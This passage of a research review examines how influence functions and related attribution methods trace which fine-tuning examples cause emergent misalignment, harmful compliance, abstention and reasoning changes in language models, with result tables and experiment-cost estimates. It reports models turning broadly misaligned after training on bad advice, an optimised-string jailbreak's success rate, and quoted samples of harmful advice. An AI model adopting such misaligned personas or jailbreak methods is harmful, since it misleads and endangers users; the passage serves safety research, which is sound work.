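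BM25 did worse where the useful text shared fewer words with the question. Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores, again leaving out direct examples. This did less damage than removing the sentences selected using EK-FAC.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, reduced the overlap on purpose. They replaced names in documents about facts with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", so that the documents taught false facts. The table gives the average share of the supporting documents that each method placed in its top 50:

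| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |

Attribution usually beat BM25 in this test, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that it consistently beats the simpler methods. In the largest model, however, the dot product did worse than BM25, and comparing the activations of the question and the document did as well as the best gradient method. In earlier tests that left the overlap in place, BM25 and activation similarity had often done better than attribution.

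A method that finds the right documents through shared words may still be useful for tracing the source of a fact, but it is much less useful for a trait. A training example of bad career advice may have hardly any words in common with a test question about a user's relationship, even if the example causes the model's harmful answer to that question.

### Finding harmful examples

Influence functions performed poorly in an early test on harmful behaviour. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with 90.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly the cause.

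For each harmful answer, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked training example was also harmful. It was in 0.3 per cent of cases for LiSSA and 7.3 per cent for DataInf, both approximate influence functions, 0.1 per cent for gradient similarity, and 97.7 per cent for activation similarity. Choosing at random would have given 8 per cent. LiSSA and gradient similarity scored far below chance, which suggests a systematic bias, perhaps because a few harmless examples had large gradients and dominated every ranking.

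Li, Zhao and colleagues gave three reasons for the failure:

- Damping can overwhelm the Hessian, so that its inverse hardly differs from a multiple of the identity matrix. The influence function then reduces to gradient similarity.
- It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients become unstable.
- Changes in parameters do not necessarily reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless training moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but had very different effects.

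The first reason fits their results, but later experiments used better approximations of the Hessian. In *Under the Influence*, for example, K-FAC did better than gradient similarity on all four grammatical phenomena. The third reason is weaker because the influence formula depends on the direction in which the parameters move as well as the distance. Two equally long steps in different directions can have opposite effects on behaviour.

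The success of activation similarity also depended on the data. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions, such as a request for ways to recycle paper, so they differed from the harmful ones in subject as well as harmfulness. A method could find the harmful examples by matching subject alone.

Jiao and colleagues tested this by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. They measured the average precision of each ranking, which is 1 if every unsafe example comes first and less than 0.01 for a random order. For Llama 3.2 1B, the results were:

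| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, activation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585. The look-alikes share the subject of the unsafe examples but should have the opposite effect, because training on refusals makes a model more likely to refuse. A method that ranks them near the top is detecting subject or style rather than the difference in behaviour. WildGuard avoided most of these mistakes because it classifies each example as harmful or harmless. But it flags only visibly harmful examples, whether or not they influenced the model.

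The gradient methods also did better with cosine similarity than with dot products, which supports the idea that large gradients distorted the rankings in 2024. Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that LESS, another method based on cosine similarity, ranked as most toxic, and found that retraining without them made the model safer.

### From facts and grammar to diffuse traits

A trait such as hostility or skipped reasoning may be diffuse, with many examples each contributing a little to it. The tests on facts suggest that influence estimates would struggle with such a trait. EK-FAC lost over a third of its recall when the number of documents per function rose to 50, and the Twitter/X experiment had more than 40,000 short posts. It isn't safe to extrapolate from the first experiment to the second, but the posts are probably far more redundant than the documents.

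Averaging the top ten tokens, the remedy for dilution, may not transfer either. It makes sense when a few words state a fact, but hostility might be concentrated in a few insults or spread through a whole post. Skipped reasoning is harder still, because the evidence is partly missing steps, which have no tokens to score. The best tokens to score may be those that end the reasoning or begin the answer, since Teknium and colleagues changed how long a model reasoned by training on end markers alone. Posts on Twitter/X have no such markers. The log-odds loss is more likely to help, although it would also give more weight to stock phrases that the model predicts confidently.

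The grammar study is more encouraging because its target, an average preference over hundreds of sentence pairs, resembles a trait more closely than a single fact does. The influential sentences also affected this preference as a group, even though most lacked the construction. However, the test pairs had the same form as the pairs used to rank the training data. To test a trait, researchers would rank the data using one kind of prompt, such as requests for advice, and measure how removing the influential data affects responses to another, such as casual conversation.

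The results with safe look-alikes are the most relevant to personas, and they point to a risk that the tests on grammar mostly avoid, which is that a method may mistake resemblance for influence. Hostile and friendly posts about the same subject differ in the property of interest but have much else in common. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests methods that search for the source of an answer, and it includes a useful device for such cases. Its "anti-documents" keep the subject, names and style of an article but delete or change the facts needed for the answer. A method that relies on resemblance will rank an anti-document highly, even though the document does not support the answer.

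A test for traits could use the same method. Researchers would write short and long versions of each post in both a hostile and a friendly tone, then fine-tune a model on all four versions. Retraining without the hostile posts, and separately without the short ones, would show which property caused the trait. If hostility was the cause but the influence scores ranked short friendly posts above long hostile ones, the scores would be tracking length.

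## From influential examples to the property responsible

To choose or write new training data, a developer needs to know which property puts an example near the top of an influence ranking. Paulo and colleagues found the most influential examples of bad advice and confirmed the choice by retraining, but could not establish how those examples differed from the rest.

### Unequal influence among harmful examples

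They worked with three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from each. They then removed a fifth of the examples in various ways and trained 12 new models each time, combining four initialisation seeds with three orderings of the data. For career advice, the results were:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
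|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, the safety classifier, labels all of this advice unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by the probabilities behind those labels. To test whether it could tell bad advice from good, they made a second dataset that was half good advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples selected by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth selected by WildGuard, so recognising harmful examples is evidently a different task from finding the ones that change a model most.

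The size of the training set doesn't explain these results, which barely changed when the researchers repeated some examples to keep the number of updates constant. The ranking was also informative well away from its two ends. When the researchers trained a separate model on each tenth of the data, the model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. Even the least influential examples made the model misaligned, so a low score doesn't mean an example is harmless.

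The ranking may partly reflect how well an example teaches bad advice in general. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad answers within the training domain slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for the full dataset. A property that makes bad advice easier to learn would raise the rate of bad answers both inside and outside that domain, without having any special connection with a harmful persona.

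Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were much lower, mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, with some negative for career and education advice. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, misalignment usually changed less than when they used OLMo's own. An example's wording is the same for every model, so wording alone cannot explain why the rankings differ. Either the same property affects models differently, or the relevant property depends partly on how the text relates to what a model has already learned.

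### What the influential answers have in common

Paulo and colleagues suspected five properties: how wrong the advice is, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user is, how subtle the error is, and how confident the answer sounds. They had a language model rate every example on each. The influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate. Selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence.

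They conclude that the main cause could be another property or a combination of several. The ratings could also be inaccurate. If a judge measures wrongness poorly, its ratings will select examples less well than influence scores do, even if wrongness is the whole cause.

The paper lists the ten most influential examples and ten of the least influential. One of the most influential tells an engineer to learn only HTML and CSS for a job in DevOps, which mostly involves running servers. Another tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential are milder. One recommends a beginners' course to someone with 14 years of experience. The words "only", "solely" or "exclusively" appear in six of the most influential answers and none of the least influential, while "might", "could" or "consider" appear in six of the least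 influential and none of the most influential. The most influential answers average 41 words and the least influential 54.

Absurd advice, absolute wording and brevity occur together in these 20 answers, although length did not predict influence across the dataset. To separate the effect of absurd advice from that of absolute wording, a researcher could write the same bad advice in absolute and in tentative wording and train a model on each version.

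### Regressing scores on properties

With thousands of scored examples, a researcher can look for such patterns more systematically by fitting

*s*ᵢ = β₀ + Σ βₖ*x*ᵢₖ + ε

where *s*ᵢ is the influence score of example *i* and *x*ᵢₖ is its value for property *k*. Each βₖ estimates how much the score changes when one property changes and the other measured properties stay the same. The regression needs no further training runs.

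Correlated properties have to share the credit. Suppose there are two, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as are the scores. If their correlations with the scores are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and their correlation with each other is *r*, then

β₁ = (*c*₁ − *r c*₂) / (1 − *r*²)

and the formula for β₂ swaps *c*₁ and *c*₂. With *r* = 0.9 and both *c*₁ and *c*₂ equal to 0.5, each coefficient is 0.26. If *c*₁ were 0.52 and *c*₂ were 0.48, the coefficients would be 0.46 and 0.06. A tiny difference in the data moves almost all the credit to one property, because of the variance inflation that correlated predictors cause.

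Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used regression to predict, before any training, whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular failure such as deception. One predictor was a language model's rating of how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure. Another was the dataset's highest such rating for any failure. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.97. The highest rating received a coefficient of +2.81 and the specific rating −0.79, which would suggest that coherently teaching deception makes it less likely. But used alone, the specific rating predicted more failure, and removing it from the regression made the forecasts no worse. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the negative sign as an artefact of the correlation.

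### A regression that names the wrong property

If two correlated properties were both measured perfectly, more data would eventually show how much of the trait to attribute to each. Measurement error is a more serious problem, because it can cause most of the trait to be attributed to the wrong property however much data there is.

Suppose that the influence of a post depends entirely on its hostility and that its length has no effect. Hostile posts tend to be short, with a correlation of 0.8 between hostility and shortness. The researcher can count words exactly but has to rely on a judge for hostility, and the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with true hostility. If the judge's errors are unrelated to length, the ratings and shortness have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The coefficients are then:

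| | True effect | Correlation with the scores | Regression coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostility, as rated by the judge | 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Shortness | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The regression names shortness, which does nothing. It does so because word count is a better measure of hostility here than the judge's ratings are. In general, if *a* is the correlation between the ratings and true hostility, and *r* is the correlation between shortness and true hostility, the coefficients are

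hostility rating: *a*(1 − *r*²) / (1 − *a*²*r*²)

shortness: *r*(1 − *a*²) / (1 − *a*²*r*²)

Shortness gets the larger coefficient whenever *r* is greater than *a*. Random errors in the influence scores would shrink both coefficients by the same factor and leave their order unchanged, but systematic errors could change it. For example, cosine similarity can rank short texts too high or too low, so a large coefficient for shortness may come from the scoring method rather than the model.

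The coefficient for shortness still suggests a hypothesis that a matched contrast can test. The researcher writes a short and a long version of each post, equally hostile, and trains separate models on the two sets. If both models give hostile answers 12 per cent of the time, to use invented figures, shortness is not the cause. A second contrast compares hostile and friendly versions of equal length, and might give rates of 20 and 4 per cent. The judge's errors matter less in this experiment because the researcher sets the hostility of each version instead of measuring it. If some rewrites fail to become hostile, the experiment will underestimate the effect of hostility, but it won't wrongly attribute that effect to length.

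### From difficulty scores to a retraining test

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used influence scores to examine one property of the training data, question difficulty, and then retrained. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, used EK-FAC to estimate how much each trace raised the probability of correct answers, and averaged these scores by question difficulty. Hard mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematical reasoning and also helped with programming, while easy programming tasks were the most useful for programming.

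To test this, they replaced easy mathematics problems with harder ones and hard programming tasks with easier ones, keeping the number of examples the same. They also built a set with the opposite changes. Accuracy after retraining, in per cent, was:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| Harder mathematics, easier programming | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
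| Easier mathematics, harder programming | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

The recommended mixture did best on all four tests. Kou and colleagues describe the opposite mixture as the worst, but it beat the original mixture on both AIME competitions. The rise from 10 to 20 per cent on AIME 2024 is only three problems. The 5.3-point gap between the recommended and opposite mixtures on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is better evidence that the direction of the change matters. In a model twice the size, that gap was 1.7 points, and the two mixtures tied on AIME 2025.

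Averaging scores by difficulty amounts to a regression with one predictor, so the estimated effect of difficulty includes the effects of anything correlated with it. Harder problems usually have longer traces, and the new training sets probably differed in trace length too. A matched contrast would compare hard and easy problems with traces of equal length. The experiment also changed the mathematics and programming data together, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

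Kou and colleagues tested a second property more directly by having GPT-4o cut from each trace any search for another approach that came after the right answer. Retraining on the edited traces lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 73.8 per cent on MATH500 and from 33.8 to 32.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench. This agrees with the finding in *First Try Matters* that training on traces with more repeated checking raises accuracy. But the cuts also shortened the traces, and Kou and colleagues did not compare them with cuts of equally long passages of another kind.

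### Web documents and model-written dialogues

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) began with features inside the model instead of influence scores. They fine-tuned four models on harmful advice, and separate copies on harmless advice from the same domains, then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active in the models trained on harmful advice. Some of these features controlled the trait. Strengthening one of them in a copy of Gemma 3 27B trained on harmless advice made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

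They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. Documents near the top included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. When they fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each feature, 21 of the 23 features became more active, as expected.

Stronger features did not reliably lead to misaligned behaviour. For three features, Vetter and colleagues tidied up the documents, added a suitable user request to each, and fine-tuned models on the results. They also had GPT-4o-mini use the same documents as inspiration for new dialogues, and made a control set of dialogues from random documents. With 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate, the rates for the two Gemma models, in per cent, were:

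| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-written documents | 2.3 | 73.3 | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Dialogues based on those documents | 6.3 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Dialogues based on random documents | 3.8 | – | 4.0 | – |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that relevant content isn't enough, and that either the dialogue format or the phrasing of model-written text plays an important part. The comparison with random documents shows that content also matters. They attribute most of the effect to content, which is true for Gemma 3, where it accounts for 6.5 of the 10.4 points, but not for Gemma 2, where it accounts for 2.5 of 6.3.

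The misalignment rates overstate how clearly the human-written documents failed to produce the trait, because incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned. Among coherent answers alone, the rate for Gemma 3 was 6.7 per cent after training on documents and 11.5 per cent after training on dialogues, while for Gemma 2 it was 8.6 per cent and 7.5 per cent respectively. Few answers were coherent after training on documents, and a damaged model may give harmful answers for reasons unrelated to a persona. The experiment therefore shows that the documents mostly disrupted the models, but not whether human-written text could produce the trait in a model that stayed coherent.

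Separating the effect of format from that of phrasing would take two more training sets. In one, people would write dialogues based on the documents. In the other, GPT-4o-mini would paraphrase the documents without changing their format, as in a control rewrite. Changing the format while keeping the content, as Li, Dai and colleagues did with advice and code, tests whether the format itself contributes to the trait, which no ranking of documents can do.

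A property that explains the trait in one dataset may not explain it in another. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a version of OLMo 3.1 32B trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a version trained on bad medical advice. This significantly increased misalignment, whereas removing the second model's own direction reduced it.

### Rewriting the influential examples

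Editing influential examples leaves most of their other properties unchanged, whereas deleting them removes all their properties at once. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 instruction examples, then selected the 1,600 predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. For each group, they retrained four models after deleting the examples, after doubling their weight, and after replacing the responses but keeping the prompts.

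Deleting and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Replacing the responses with refusals raised abstention in every model. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
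| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The random examples received refusals from the same set of templates, so the wording of the refusals cannot explain why rewriting the selected examples worked better. The ranking had identified prompts where changing the response makes an unusually large difference. Many of these prompts were about things nobody could know, such as the social security number of a fictional character.

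This doesn't show what caused abstention in the original model. The rewriting adds 1,600 direct demonstrations of the trait, and Luo and colleagues stress that its effect is not the one that influence scores predict. Deleting examples does test that prediction, but here the results gave it little support. Paulo and colleagues had more success with deletion, but they removed 20 per cent of the data rather than 2.5 per cent and averaged over 12 runs, so they could detect smaller effects.

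A smaller edit would be more useful for identifying the property responsible. In the career advice, a researcher could replace "learn only HTML" with "you might start with HTML" in the influential answers, and make the same kind of change in randomly chosen ones. If absolute wording is responsible, editing the influential answers should reduce misalignment about as much as deleting them does, and editing the random answers should reduce it less because fewer of them contain such wording. If neither edit makes much difference, the advice itself is the more likely cause.

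### Patterns in flagged data

A language model can also propose properties by reading the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, a model samples 100 to 200 examples from a dataset and writes a short report on patterns that might corrupt a model trained on it. To forecast each failure, Chen and colleagues turned these reports into ratings and combined them with how often the failure had followed fine-tuning on other datasets and how prone the target model already was to it. On 426 test cases with new models and new datasets, 80 per cent of the time the forecast was higher for a case in which the failure appeared than for one in which it didn't.

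They then used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations in UltraChat, a public chat dataset. This removed 244 conversations, so they also deleted 244 at random as a control. Their measure was the increase after fine-tuning in how often a model picked the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions, averaged over 15 failures. In percentage points, the increases were:

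| Model | All conversations | Flagged ones removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing the flagged conversations worked better than random removal in two models but worse in GPT-4.1. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering had no clear advantage over leaving the data alone. This is a hard test because ordinary conversations contain little misalignment to remove. When the researchers added sycophantic business advice as 10 per cent of the data, filtering reduced the increase by 26 per cent in Qwen and 59 per cent in Nemotron. So the method can find a known cause, but the GPT-4.1 result suggests that the patterns it flags elsewhere may not be causes.

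In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of filtering but did not identify the property responsible. They scored 939,343 instruction examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, and removed the highest-scoring fifth. In Qwen 3 1.7B, this reduced the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to harmful requests from 47.7 to 37 per cent. When they instead removed the fifth that a language-model judge rated least safe, the rate was 47.3 per cent.

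Few of the removed examples looked harmful. They more often included failed runs of Python code, arithmetic told as a story, and direct answers to simple coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established" and suggest removing only the mathematics examples with Python errors, then retraining. That would show whether those examples matter, but not whether the errors are responsible, because traces with errors may also be longer or come from harder problems. Deleting only the error messages and keeping the rest of each trace would test the effect of the errors more directly.

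### The cost of each route

A researcher with five candidate properties can rank the examples, run a regression and test the most promising property. Alternatively, they can skip the ranking and run a full factorial experiment on all 32 combinations.

Let σ be the standard deviation between training runs. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size δ takes about 31.4 × (σ/δ)² runs, half with the property and half without it. This is true of a single matched contrast and also of each main effect in a full factorial design, where the same runs serve all five properties. Rounding up to complete designs gives these totals:

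| Size of effect | One matched contrast | Five separate contrasts | Full factorial design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3σ | 4 | 20 | 32 |
| 2σ | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| σ | 32 | 160 | 32 |
| σ/2 | 126 | 630 | 128 |

The ranking adds fairly little computation, since EK-FAC takes roughly as much as three training runs when fine-tuning goes through the data once. With an effect of 2σ and a correct first guess, the whole sequence takes the equivalent of about 11 runs, compared with 32 for the factorial design. If the first three guesses are wrong, the fourth contrast brings the total to 35. For effects of σ or less, even a correct first guess saves no computation, because one contrast needs about as many runs as the factorial design does for all five properties.

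Confirming the ranking by retraining would use up the saving. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models per condition, so they needed 24 runs to compare removing influential examples with removing random ones. A researcher who only wants to identify the property can skip this step, because the matched contrast tests the property directly and a bad ranking would only lead to one wasted contrast.

The larger reduction in work comes from preparing fewer texts. With 5,900 examples, a matched contrast needs two versions of each, or 11,800 texts. A factorial design needs a version of each example for every combination of properties, or 188,800 texts. Some combinations may also be hard to write, such as advice that is subtle, clearly wrong and overconfident.

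On the other hand, the factorial design estimates all ten pairwise interactions between properties, which single contrasts don't measure. An interaction can determine whether a property has any visible effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned when the users in the training data hadn't asked for insecure code, but not when they had requested it for teaching. A contrast between secure and insecure code that used only teaching requests would therefore have found no effect.

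Researchers can also combine the two routes by using the ranking to find candidates for a factorial experiment. Without a ranking, few researchers looking for the causes of unsafe behaviour would have listed failed Python runs as a candidate.
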